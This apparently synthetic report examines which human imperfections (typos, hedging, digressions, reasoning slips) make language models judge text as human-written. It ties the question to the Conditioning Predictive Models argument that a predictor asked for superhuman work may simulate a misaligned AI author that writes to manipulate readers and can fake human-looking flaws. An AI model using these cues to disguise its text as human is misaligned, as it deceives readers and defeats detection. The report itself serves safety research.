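# Which human imperfections a language model treats as evidence of human authorship

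## Why a predictive model's guess about the author matters

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the internet, adjusting the numbers inside it until it gives high probability to the token that comes next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. A model with only this training is called a base model. Most people only use post-trained models, which companies have trained further to act as assistants. Both kinds write by picking a token, adding it to the text and then picking the next one.

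To predict text well, a language model has to guess at things the text does not state, including who wrote it. A hospital doctor, a crime novelist and a veterinary student would continue a page that begins "The patient arrived at four in the morning" quite differently. The model isn't told which of them is writing, so it has to base its predictions on evidence in the text, such as vocabulary, sentence length or a misspelt drug name. It has to use the same kind of evidence for a newer question, whether the author is a person or an AI system. The probability it assigns to either answer, openly or only in its internal states, is its authorship estimate. A cue is an observable property of a text that could bear on the answer. Typing errors, hedging, digressions, uneven polish, idiosyncratic style and reasoning mistakes are all plausible cues to a human author, and models have some ability to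 tell AI text from human text.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) connects this estimate to the question of what people could safely do with a very capable model that only predicts. It compares the process that collects and filters internet text to a camera that turns the world into training data instead of images. On this view, a prompt is one observation from that camera. The model infers which states of the world would most likely have produced the observation, then predicts the text that would follow from those states.

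The author is one of those hidden states, and so are the author's surroundings, which heavily influence what people write. Hubinger and colleagues offer the backward inference as a way of thinking about a predictor, and the argument doesn't need the model to carry out the calculation literally. It does require that a user can condition the model only on observations, never on facts. Putting a human name at the top of a page shows the model a byline, but doesn't make it true, in the world the model is predicting, that a human wrote the page.

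### From a request for better work to an AI author

Hubinger and colleagues defend a plan to have the model predict the most useful things that humans would write. Their running example is research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. They think text by humans, even rather unusual ones, is likely to be fairly safe to read and act on, but they don't think this of text by AI systems in general.

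A predictive model's guess about the author can change the quality of its work. Given only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote an essay explaining that no single solution exists, which is roughly what a real article under that title would have contained in 2023. When the researchers presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model at least appeared to make a real attempt at a solution. Users who want better work are therefore tempted to describe ever more impressive circumstances in their prompts.

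The further a piece of work exceeds what people usually produce, the less likely it is to have a human author. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with chess. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game most likely came from two exceptional human players. By 2022, a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer, because the population of players who could have produced it had changed. If a user asks for research beyond what people would plausibly write, an AI system may be its most likely author, and a good predictor will then predict that system's output.

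A model's guess that an AI wrote the text could be dangerous because some of the AI systems that could have written it might be misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their makers did not intend, and might write to manipulate the reader. The training data need not contain any such system. The model only has to represent the possibility of one, as people easily do. The model does not have to be superintelligent itself, either. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher doing their best to act as a malign superintelligence would, whose advice nobody should take even if the researcher's abilities are ordinary.

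An AI author could be benign, and the paper considers conditioning on worlds where aligned systems are more likely, but it cautions that the user would already need a good idea of how to build such a system. The paper also acknowledges that it is uncertain whether post-trained models still behave as predictors. If they don't, the argument applies to base models but much less to the assistants that people use.

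### The article test

Hubinger and colleagues illustrated the step about authorship with a small demonstration. They gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "The future of AI", and it wrote five bland paragraphs on jobs, misuse and the importance of staying informed. They then added the words "This article was written by", and the model completed the sentence with "an AI writer".

They inferred that by the end of the text the model assigned most of its probability to an AI author. When they put the same words directly under the title, before there was an article, the model completed them with "Sophia". The article itself may have changed the estimate, because the model had produced text typical of AI systems and its later prediction took that into account. They also suggest that AI-written articles may simply name the author at the end instead of the beginning more often than human-written ones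 do.

The completion was correct, but the test is weak evidence. The model was post-trained, and as the authors point out, that further training may have disposed it to describe itself as an AI. They could reproduce the output on the same day but not later, apparently because the model behind the service had changed. The setting they used also makes the model choose the most probable next token every time, so the result shows that "an" and then "AI" were more probable than any alternative, but not that they had more than half the probability. Sophia is also the name of a well-known humanoid robot, which makes the contrasting answer less clearly human than it looks. Still, the test establishes that the question has an answer one can look for.

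### Odds, likelihood ratios and base rates

How far a cue should move an authorship estimate is a matter of probability, and the handiest tool is Bayes' rule in its odds form:

odds of human to AI, given the cue = odds before the cue × (probability of the cue if human ÷ probability of the cue if AI)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the cue is in text by one kind of author than in text by the other. The odds before the cue come from the base rate, which is the share of that kind of text that AI writes.

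Suppose a college receives a batch of essays and AI wrote one in five of them. The odds that a given essay is human are 4 to 1. If 30% of the human essays contain a typing error and only 3% of the AI essays do, the likelihood ratio is 10, so an essay with a typing error has odds of 40 to 1, or a probability of about 98%, that a human wrote it. The absence of a typing error is much weaker evidence. It occurs in 70% of the human essays and 97% of the AI essays, a ratio of about 0.72, which lowers the probability of a human author from 80% to 74%.

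If AI instead writes nineteen essays in twenty and nothing else changes, the odds that a human wrote the essay start at 1 to 19. The typing error still multiplies them by ten, but that only takes them to 10 to 19, so the essay remains more likely to be AI's work.

The likelihood ratios for several cues can be multiplied only if the cues are independent among authors of the same kind, human or model. Typing errors and grammatical slips are not independent, since a writer in a hurry makes both, so multiplying their ratios would overstate the evidence for human authorship.

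The arithmetic gives the conclusion a well-informed judge should reach, but a model may reach a different one. Cue validity is how well a cue separates human from AI text in a given kind of writing. Cue use is how strongly, and in which direction, the cue moves the model's estimate. A model could ignore a valid cue or rely on a worthless one, and much of the interest of the experimental work is in the difference between cue validity and cue use.

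The odds form also exposes the hardest point in Hubinger and colleagues' argument. Suppose a model assigns a probability of one in ten thousand to a malign superintelligence already existing, and that such a system could make the world show whatever the user conditions on. The probability of the observation, given that system, is then close to 1. If the user asks for something that had a one-in-a-million chance of arising by ordinary human effort, the odds are about 100 to 1 in favour of the superintelligence. A request is therefore safe only if what it asks for is at least as probable as the hidden AI. Human-looking flaws would not help, because an author able to fake any observation can also fake a typing error, and the likelihood ratio of the error falls to 1. Elsewhere in the paper, Hubinger and colleagues soften the assumption, granting that future systems would not know exactly what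 users will condition on and could not always match it. To the extent that this is true, the minimum safe probability drops and cues regain some of their value, though they still work best against AI text that nobody has disguised.

### How the base rate moved in 2026

In 2023 Hubinger and colleagues expected the problem to worsen for two reasons. As AI text became more common, any given article would be more likely to have an AI author, and as AI systems improved, strong work in particular would be more likely to come from AI. The clearest example since then is in mathematics, where until recently a correct proof of a famous open problem was about the best possible evidence of a human author.

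OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports first-hand one of the results that ended this. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and the question of whether an initially smooth flow can break down had been open for roughly ninety years. An internal OpenAI system proved that it can, by showing that a fluid starting from rest under a smooth external force can reach unbounded speed in finite time. Groups of AI agents worked on the problem, and the group that succeeded had on the order of 10,000 running at once. It found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Putting the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, took another 17 hours. The system produced the proof, though employees chose the problem, directed groups towards different versions of it and passed useful findings between them.

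In October, OpenAI published a broad range of further results. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a product sold to the public, according to the company's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Palazzolo counted 722 papers in *How OpenAI Beat Math*. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent.

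The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows that it can be harder to establish who wrote something than whether it is correct. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted it. They congratulated Alpöge in their statement and did not mention AI. Alpöge wrote in his own announcement that he made the discovery "working with Claude", Anthropic's model, as quoted in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026). The Lean developer Breitner simply calls the proof "AI-written" in *Riemann con leche* (2026). *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis,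 checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays a description of months of work with Claude under expert guidance, unlike the single prompts behind most of OpenAI's October results. A text's ideas and its prose can have different authors, so the question of whether its author is a human or an AI may have no single answer.

Torres reports that on the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a human, Alessandro Masullo, and within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Two documents are too few to establish a base rate. But someone guessing which of the two a human wrote, knowing only that one had passed every check and the other had reported problems, would now have some reason to pick the one with problems, whereas in 2020 they would have had none.

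A model's behaviour depends on the base rate it has learned, which can lag behind the true one. In the training text of a base model with a 2024 cutoff, humans prove the great theorems, so the model may attribute a correct proof to a human long after human authorship has stopped being the likely explanation. Hubinger and colleagues make the general point that the model's probabilities, not the user's, determine which requests are dangerous.

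### Six imperfections and two questions

The most modest remedy in *Conditioning Predictive Models* is to limit the strength of the work requested, by asking only for what a human could plausibly have done and not asking for more impressive work once the answers stop improving. Another possible remedy is to keep in the text the imperfections that people leave and AI systems mostly don't. This report considers six of them.

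- A typing error is a wrong, missing, doubled or transposed character; together with slips of spelling and grammar that leave the claim or argument unchanged, it belongs to the surface errors.
- Hedging is wording that presents a claim as less than certain, such as "probably" or "as far as anyone knows".
- A digression is a passage that leaves the main line of a text for something the argument could do without.
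- Uneven polish is a difference in care between parts of the same text, say a finished introduction followed by sections that are barely more than notes.
- Idiosyncratic style is a habit of wording, punctuation or arrangement that one writer has and most others lack.
- A reasoning mistake is a step that does not follow from what came before it, or a conclusion that rests on a false statement of fact.

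Which of these imperfections make a model more likely to judge that the author is human? Hubinger and colleagues included a similar question among their open problems. They proposed showing models an expert and an amateur performance of the same task, measuring how often the models attribute each to an AI, and checking whether those attributions match what humans and AI systems are good at.

It also matters which of the six imperfections a text can contain and still be correct where correctness counts. A misspelt "therefore" leaves a proof sound, but a mistyped exponent may not. A false step in the reasoning is exactly what a reader of proofs wants to exclude, however human it looks. A flaw can also affect more than its own sentence, because a model that continues the text may write worse as a result.

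## How a model's estimate of authorship is measured

Researchers who write about a model's estimate of who wrote a text may mean the answer the model gives when asked, what a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states) can recover while the model reads, or the author implied by how the model continues the text. For example, a model that continues a page of careless notes with more careless notes is predicting a careless author, regardless of what it would answer if asked.

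In Hubinger and colleagues' argument, the implied author determines whether a predictive model continues a text as a human researcher or as an AI system. Nearly all the measurements, however, are of the model's answers and internal states. Answers are easy for anyone to collect, but in small models, at least, they often disagree with the internal states.

### Cue validity, cue use and sensitivity

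In the 1950s the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed a way to describe how judges assess things they cannot observe directly. A doctor infers an infection from a rash and a temperature, and a reader infers authorship from the text. Brunswik pictured these cues as a lens between the world and the judgment. On the world's side is cue validity, which is how closely a cue is related to the thing being judged. On the judge's side is cue use, which is how much the judge relies on that cue. Good judges match their cue use to cue validity.

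Psychologists later put the idea into an equation:

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Here r is the correlation between the judgments and the truth. Rₑ measures how well the listed cues together predict the truth, and Rₛ how closely the judge follows those cues. G, the matching index, compares the judge's weights for the cues with the weights that best predict the truth. It is high if the two sets match and negative if the judge weights the cues backwards. The term with C covers any agreement between the judgments and the truth that the listed cues miss. If Rₑ is 0.5, Rₛ is 0.8 and C is zero, a G of 0.9 gives an r of 0.36. A G of −0.6 gives an r of −0.24, which is worse than chance even though the judge uses real cues quite consistently.

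The other tool comes from signal detection theory. Take one AI text and one human text at random and ask how often the judge finds the AI text the more AI-like of the two. If that share is A, then sensitivity is

d′ = √2 × z(A)

where z converts the share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A judge who picks correctly half the time has a d′ of 0. Picking correctly in 76% of pairs gives a d′ of 1, and 92% gives a d′ of 2. A judge who is right in only 24% of pairs has a d′ of −1.

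Sensitivity (d′) doesn't measure how suspicious an essay must seem before the judge calls it AI-written. A teacher may call every essay human and still, if pressed, find the AI essays slightly more suspicious, in which case d′ is above zero even though the teacher has identified none of them. Such a bias shifts all the judgments in the same direction, so it can't reverse their order. A negative d′ therefore needs another explanation, such as the judge mistaking signs of human writing for signs of AI writing, or vice versa.

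### What small models represent and what they answer

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, applied both tools to six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and to their post-trained versions. They come from the Gemma, Qwen, OLMo and Apertus families, whose developers let anyone download them, so their internal states are open to inspection. The texts were German and came in three kinds:

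- 300 chat messages, cut to their first 25 words. Students wrote 61 of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote the rest under instructions to sound like a private group chat.
- 103 segments of newspaper articles, 38 by a local journalist and 65 by GPT-5.4.
- 238 summaries of textbook chapters, with a human and a ChatGPT summary of each of 119 chapters.

Laubrock asked each model for one word, "Mensch" (human) or "KI" (AI), and compared the probabilities it gave the two words instead of letting it write an answer. This also works for a base model, because the question is text it can complete. Laubrock averaged the results over both orders of the two options, which removed some of the effect of their order.

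The internal states contained plenty of information about authorship. Two thirds of the way through the network, the probes reached a median d′ of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the textbook summaries. These values correspond to judging about 83%, 97% and more than 99% of pairs correctly. When Laubrock shuffled the labels, the probes fell to chance, so they had not just memorised the texts.

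The answers reflected little of this. Many scores were close to chance, and a good number were below it. The post-trained Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, or −1.30 in its usual chat format, and Gemma 3 12B scored −0.81 and −1.09 on the chats. These scores are negative because the graded preference behind the answers leaned further towards "AI" for human texts than for AI texts. The answers themselves were not mostly wrong, and often they barely varied. In 23 of 36 conditions a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. The base version of OLMo 2 called 89% of the chats AI with the options in one order and none of them with the options in the other.

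A probe finds information about authorship that someone with labelled examples could extract, but its success does not show that the model has combined that information into anything like an estimate and failed to report it. A classifier that used only word frequencies did as well as the probes or better, with a d′ of 1.73 on the chats. A probe on the averaged input embeddings, the numbers that represent the words before the network processes them, did roughly as well.

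Post-training reduced sensitivity on average. With identical prompts, the post-trained model was less sensitive than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the mean change across the six families was −0.34 (95% interval −0.56 to −0.11). Gemma 3 12B's sensitivity on the textbook summaries fell from 1.64 to 0.68, equivalent to a drop from about 88% to 68% of pairs judged correctly. The effect varied a lot, however. OLMo 2 improved on the chats, and only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decrease under all three prompt wordings that Laubrock tried. Where developers had released intermediate versions, most of the drop came in the first stage of post-training, when a model learns to imitate example conversations.

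Laubrock also told the models what share of the texts AI had written, so their responses can be compared with Bayes' rule. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% changes the prior odds of AI authorship from 1:4 to 4:1, which should multiply the odds for every text by 16. The odds rose by a factor of between 1.2 and 4 in the base models, but by a factor of at least 39 in five of the six post-trained models and more than 50,000 in the most extreme case. This is partly because post-trained models give more extreme probabilities in general. The effect also depended on the wording. Naming the human share first cut the shift in the smaller Gemma model's log-odds by about half. Laubrock speculates that a post-trained model treats the sentence stating the share less as background information and more as a hint about the expected answer. Whatever the reason, a user who tells a post-trained model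 how common AI text is can't assume that it will weigh the information sensibly.

### Cues that reverse between genres

For the chats, Laubrock measured 34 properties, including sentence length, lexical diversity and the share of nouns, and used the lens model to estimate how the models weighted them. Most of the post-trained models weighted them backwards. G was −0.49 and −0.58 for the two Gemma models, −0.61 for Qwen3 and −0.57 for Apertus after the first stage of post-training. The models treated long words, adjectives, nouns and hard-to-read sentences as signs of AI. But in this corpus the students used more adjectives and long words, while the AI messages had more verbs and adverbs and a more varied vocabulary.

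One explanation is that the models learned an outdated stereotype. Earlier assistants wrote formally, and people have written a great deal about how formal and impersonal AI text is, but a 2026 model told to write like a friend in a group chat does not write that way. Laubrock could not test this explanation directly, and OLMo 2 does not fit it well, since after post-training it weighted the same properties mostly the right way, with a G of +0.37. If the explanation is right, what a model has learned about AI writing will keep going out of date, as its learned base rate can.

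The cues also depend on genre, and some that mark AI text in a newspaper mark human text in a group chat. Laubrock trained a probe on the newspaper segments and applied it unchanged to the chats. In the Gemma models it reached a median d′ of about −0.46, so it picked the wrong text in more than 60% of pairs. Word-frequency classifiers trained on a separate set of news articles also got the chats the wrong way round, so the reversal was not specific to the models' internal states. Probes trained on the chats transferred to the news with the right sign, though weakly.

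To see whether training could cause such a mistake, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 correctly labelled judgments of news texts. Its d′ rose to 4.28 on other news texts of the same kind, 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries. On the chats it fell to −0.58, although a probe could still detect the chats' authorship from the model's internal states about as well as before. The fine-tuned model's preferences on individual chats correlated at 0.68 with the scores of a probe trained only on news. With random labels instead of correct ones, the correlation was 0.04.

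Every label in that training set was true, but the model still did worse than chance on a kind of text the set did not cover. A list of human-looking flaws may also fail on new kinds of text, because a cue's likelihood ratio depends on the genre, the AI system and the instructions given to that system. If any of these changes, the ratio could cross 1, and a flaw that was evidence of human authorship would become evidence of AI authorship.

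### Three generations of models as judges

Small models might just be bad at judging authorship. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models of different ages on the same task. Two of the models dated from 2023 or early 2024, five from 2024–25 and eight from 2026. The researchers took 1,000 human texts from a public collection and had each model write a text from every matching prompt, using prompts prepared by an earlier study. Each model then judged all 16,000 texts, which gave about 233,000 usable verdicts, each with a written explanation.

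| Age of the judging model | AI texts it called human | Human texts it called AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2024 | 82–84% | 13.0% |
| 2024–25 | 40–48% | 36.5% |
| 2026 | 6–13% | 3.6% |

The oldest models labelled almost every text as human. The middle group caught more of the AI texts but also labelled more than a third of the human authors as AI, which suggests that much of the change was in the threshold for labelling a text as AI. Only the 2026 models made few errors of both kinds. The ranges in the middle column depend on which model wrote the text, and the two newer groups of judges found texts by 2026 models the hardest to classify. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the age of the judging model matters more than the age of the writing model. The figures for the oldest group are rough because it had only two models, as providers had withdrawn most of the others.

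Yuan and colleagues also compared each model's performance on its own texts with its performance on texts by other models of the same generation. Seven of the differences were statistically significant, with four models doing better on their own texts and three doing worse. Earlier work with six models, by contrast, had reported that a model recognises its own writing best.

### Prose and ideas

In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate AI's share of each document's prose and ideas separately, because the two can have different authors. Prose meant the words, and ideas meant what the author decided to say, including the claims, events and organisation. The models gave each estimate on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted 0.5 or more as AI.

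They drew 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets of peer reviews, student essays, news, fiction and other writing. Each model saw one document at a time, with no web access and no examples. The three strongest models they ran on the whole collection were OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and their accuracy fell in these ranges:

| Who wrote the document | Documents | Prose correct | Ideas correct |
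|---|---|---|---|
| Human prose, human ideas | 11,689 | 99–100% | 100% |
| AI prose, AI ideas | 16,149 | 97–99% | 93–95% |
| AI prose, human ideas | 8,539 | 81–83% | 97–98% |
| Human prose, AI ideas | 50 | 96–100% | 62–72% |

The three models averaged 94–95% on prose and 89–90% on ideas, with the four cases weighted equally. Commercial and academic detectors trained for the task did about as well. Pangram 4.1 averaged 98% on prose across the three cases the researchers scored it on, and IdeaLens averaged 87% on ideas.

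The prose score for human ideas in AI prose is low partly because Desai and colleagues count any text that has passed through a model as AI prose. In one dataset, the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words, too few to expect a reader to notice. The score for human prose with AI ideas comes from only 50 stories, all in one dataset, yet it makes up a quarter of the average. Claude Fable 5.2, which the researchers ran on only a sample of 860 documents to save money, correctly attributed the ideas in 98% of those stories, and Gemini 4 Argon did so in 30%. The averages for ideas deserve limited weight until there are more documents of this kind.

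False accusations were very rare among 9,687 English documents whose human authorship the researchers trusted. Gemini 4 Carbon judged the prose of one document to be AI-written, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each did so for 0.1% of the documents, and Pangram did so for none. Among news articles from November 2026 that Pangram had labelled human, the current models in the test called between 0.5% and 5% AI-written, except the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which called about a fifth AI-written. Some of these judgments may be correct, since nobody knows for certain who wrote the articles.

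Models have become good at this only recently. On the sample of 860 documents, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, got both labels right 27% of the time. GPT-5.2, from late 2025, managed 59%, and Claude Fable 5.2 managed 91%. Across 61 models, accuracy correlated at 0.94 with a general index of capability, so the skill seems to have improved along with general capability. Desai and colleagues suggest that exposure to AI writing during training also helps. They cite an estimate that 31% of the tokens in quality-filtered web text from August 2026 were AI-generated.

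The public datasets could have leaked into the training data of newer models, which would inflate the results, and so could the human texts that Yuan and colleagues used. Desai and colleagues checked for this with 200 stories that people published or models generated after the training cutoffs of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Accuracy was at most 3.4 points lower than on the fiction in the main collection, so leakage can't explain much of the models' performance.

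### Why small models fail where frontier models succeed

Laubrock's small models often did worse than chance in the same month that Desai and colleagues' frontier models did almost perfectly. Size and general capability account for part of the difference. Laubrock warns that the below-chance effect may be weaker or absent in larger models, and every model for which Desai and colleagues list a parameter count is larger than Laubrock's.

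But some of the same models appear in both the low and the high results, so the difference between their scores must have another cause. In a pilot with the German chats, Laubrock tested four commercial models: GPT-5.4, a smaller version of it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. None of them labelled more than 16% of the AI-written messages as AI. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written those messages, and recognised at most 7% and 14% of their own, respectively. On the sample that Desai and colleagues used, GPT-5.4 and the two Claude models labelled the prose correctly in 81–85% of documents.

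Documents in the larger study averaged 751 words, whereas the chat messages were only a few short sentences long. The prompts for the chat messages also told the models to sound natural and spontaneous, and some included a student's own messages as a guide to style. A final revision followed students' comments on what still sounded like AI. Most of the documents in public datasets come from models that were given less careful guidance.

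The pilot also separates bias from sensitivity. Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings ranked the AI message as more AI-like in 69–90% of pairs, depending on the prompt, compared with 82% for human participants. It could distinguish the messages fairly well but very rarely labelled one as AI. The small version of GPT-5.4 ranked only 20–34% of pairs correctly, the same reversed ordering that Laubrock found in the small open models. Apparently, weaker models interpret some of the cues backwards, while stronger ones interpret them roughly correctly but can still label nearly everything "human" when the text is short and informal.

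The estimate also depends on how the model is asked. Laubrock measured a preference between two words, with no room for reasoning. Desai and colleagues had their models list and weigh the evidence before giving a verdict. On about 5,500 documents, GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy on ideas rose from 85% with a bare question to 97% with definitions, structured reasoning and the joint question about prose and ideas, mostly because it stopped attributing human ideas to AI. Its accuracy on prose rose only from 88% to 90%. Reasoning seems to help with the harder question of where ideas come from, and a strong model needs less of it to recognise AI wording.

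### The reasons a model gives

When a model explains its verdicts, the explanations may show which imperfections it counts as human. Desai and colleagues collected explanations from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol for 9,728 judgments on 2,432 documents. They had GPT-6.1 Sol extract recurring features from the evidence that the two models cited, merge these across datasets, and then assign each piece of evidence to one feature or to none. The resulting catalogue lists 119 features of prose and 132 of ideas, and records whether the models cited each as evidence for or against human authorship.

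The catalogue lists the features that the models cite. Desai and colleagues caution that it doesn't show how reliable those features are (cue validity). A citation also doesn't prove that the model used the feature to reach its verdict (cue use). A model produces its explanation the way it produces any other text, by predicting what comes next, so it can easily give a plausible reason even if that reason played no part in the verdict. Yuan and colleagues make the same point about the explanations in their own study.

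Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the same verdict on who wrote the prose in 97% of documents, and the evidence they listed in their explanations had an overlap score of 0.76 out of 1. The overlap fell to 0.63 for the evidence they said had decided the verdict, and to 0.56 when the verdict was about the ideas instead of the prose. Either the two models reach the same verdicts for different reasons, or their explanations are partly made up afterwards.

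Yuan and colleagues found that models could reach opposite verdicts on the same text. In a GPT-3.5 passage on medical malpractice, DeepSeek-V3 took the detail and coherence as signs of a human author, while the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro took the even tone and predictable transitions as signs of a machine. Mixtral, an older model, mentioned coherence in 83% of its explanations when it correctly identified an AI text and in 86% when it mistook one for human writing, so a mention of coherence barely indicated which verdict it had reached.

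In 9.5% of its explanations of fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date in the text as evidence that the text was older than modern language models. This is a sensible argument, since an early enough date makes AI authorship very unlikely. But when the model argued this way about AI prose that expressed human ideas, its accuracy in judging who wrote the prose dropped from 80% to 35%, which suggests that dates were misleading it.

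Desai and colleagues then changed every year to 2026 in the 190 documents of their sample that mentioned one. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon each changed at most four of their 190 verdicts on either question, about as many as changed when the researchers ran the original documents twice. The model had given the date as a reason, but removing that reason made almost no difference. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did depend on dates, switching 29 of its verdicts on ideas to AI and only one to human. The test counts only estimates that crossed 0.5, so a date could still have shifted a model's estimate slightly without changing its verdict.

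Explanations are still useful. Having to write them out helped raise GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy on ideas, so the reasoning as a whole can affect the verdict even if the main reason the model gives does not. They also suggest cues to test. Testing a cue requires changing it, leaving everything else alone and checking whether the verdict changes.

### Recognising one's own writing

Researchers can also intervene inside the model, as Ackerman and Panickssery did with a small open model from Meta in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024). The chat version could tell its own writing from people's and the base version could not, which suggested that the chat version had become familiar with its own style during post-training. They found a vector, roughly a direction in the model's internal states, that was active when the model correctly recognised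 its own text. Adding the vector while the model read made it label texts it had not written as its own, and subtracting the vector made it label its own texts as written by someone else.

That work is now two years old and concerns one model with 8 billion parameters. According to Laubrock's summary, *From implicit to explicit* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that models' internal states carry a signature of their own writing even when the models fail to report having written it. This is the same gap between internal states and answers, but for the question "Did I write this?" rather than "Did any AI write this?" The two questions can have different answers, and post-training may have opposite effects on a model's ability to answer them. It seems to have given the Llama model the ability to recognise its own text, but it mostly weakened the ability of Laubrock's models to judge AI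 text in general.

Laubrock tried a similar intervention on the direction that separates AI from human texts. In 6 of 17 combinations of model, corpus and layer, pushing along this direction changed the answer more than pushing along control directions did. In all six, a push towards AI made the model more likely to answer "human". Laubrock treats this only as a consistency check on the idea that these models use the right information with the wrong sign, because the direction comes from the same position where the answer forms, and the six cases are the ones in which the answers were already most strongly reversed.

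### The estimate behind a continuation

The plan to keep a predictive model predicting humans requires knowing what kind of author a base model is predicting while it writes, and none of the three studies measures that directly. Desai and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both asked for verdicts, almost entirely from post-trained assistants. Laubrock studied base models, but by placing a question after a finished text. A base model completing such a question is predicting what someone would write in reply, which may have little to do with the author it was predicting just before the question.

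Laubrock's probes on the text itself come closest to measuring a model's estimate of authorship. A base model does the same computation whether it is reading or writing, and it predicts each next word from its internal state at the current one. That state contains information about authorship. Post-training seems to change this information very little, since probes trained on a base model worked nearly as well on its post-trained version. This test is informative only for the chats, because most of the probes on the other corpora were already close to the maximum score. It also does not show whether the model's next word depends on this information.

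Bayes' rule shows what a direct measurement would have to find. If h is the probability that the author is human, an ideal predictor gives each possible next token the probability

P(token) = h × P(token if human) + (1 − h) × P(token if AI)

The implied authorship estimate is the weight h. An experimenter sees only the left-hand side, and can't work out h from it without knowing how the model would predict a definitely human author and a definitely AI one. But the experimenter could test for changes in h by preparing two continuations of a passage, one typical of a human author and one typical of an AI author, then adding a typing error or a digression to the passage and checking whether the base model's preference shifts towards the human continuation. The continuations would need to avoid differing in some other way that fits the edit, since a passage with typing errors makes further typing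 errors more likely whoever the author is.

A model generating text takes its own output as input, and each token multiplies the odds of a human author by that token's likelihood ratio. If an ideal predictor samples its tokens from the mixture above, h stays the same on average, however long the text gets. If it always picks the most probable token, as GPT-3.5 did in the article test, this is no longer guaranteed, and the text can drift towards whichever author the most predictable wording suggests.

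## Spelling, typing and grammar errors

Language models seldom misspell words, so a spelling mistake looks like good evidence that a person wrote the text. The strength of that evidence depends partly on what caused the mistake. A writer who makes a typing slip knows how to spell "furiously" but types "furioulsy". A misspelling comes from not knowing, so a writer who thinks "seperate" is correct will spell it that way every time. Grammatical errors can have either cause. A writer may make a subject singular while revising and forget to change its plural verb, or may never have learned the rule. People writing in a second language also carry over habits from their first. Russian has no articles, for instance, so a Russian speaker may write "she is doctor" in an otherwise careful essay.

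The cause affects how the evidence adds up. Four different slips are something like four observations, but "seperate" four times is really only one.

A language model can't hit the wrong key, because it generates tokens instead of typing. A misspelt word usually requires an odd sequence of tokens, which training has made improbable in the middle of clean text. When a model does produce errors, it is often because it was asked for them or was given careless writing to continue.

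### Error rates in human and AI text

In *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models*, Kleinberg, Zegers and colleagues (2024) ran an automatic spellchecker over 1,085 pieces of relationship advice by people and 1,421 by GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It found 0.77 mistakes per 100 words in the human advice and 0.12 in the AI advice.

That difference separates individual texts only moderately well. Someone who took one text of each kind and guessed that the one with more mistakes was human would be right in 69% of pairs, or in 73% when the instructions asked both people and models to sound human (a d′ of about 0.7 to 0.9). Guessing that the text with more common words was human would be right far more often, in 96% and 92% of pairs respectively, because the models used rarer words. A spellchecker is also a crude measure of errors. It misses "form" typed for "from" and every purely grammatical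 error, and it can flag correct names and slang.

In *Who Wrote This?*, Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o mark the grammar errors in news articles and short stories by people and by four models of the time. Human texts typically needed 10 to 30 edits, and AI texts between 0 and 10, often close to 0. The researchers' detector, GECScore, uses a model to correct a text's grammar, then measures how similar the corrected version is to the original. If the two are very similar, it labels the text AI. When GECScore compared a human text with an AI text, it scored the AI text as more likely to be AI in about 98% of pairs of news articles and 99% of pairs of stories.

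GECScore does much better than a count of misspellings partly because its texts were longer, at 300 words or more, and probably also because it measures more than errors. Wu and colleagues suggest that a correcting model treats informal grammar and personal habits as mistakes, and that it leaves AI text alone because the wording is already the kind it would produce. The results for news articles support this. Human journalists made relatively few grammatical errors, yet the detector still separated their articles from AI ones almost perfectly. GECScore is therefore good evidence that models can distinguish human from AI wording, but weaker evidence that they do so by detecting mistakes.

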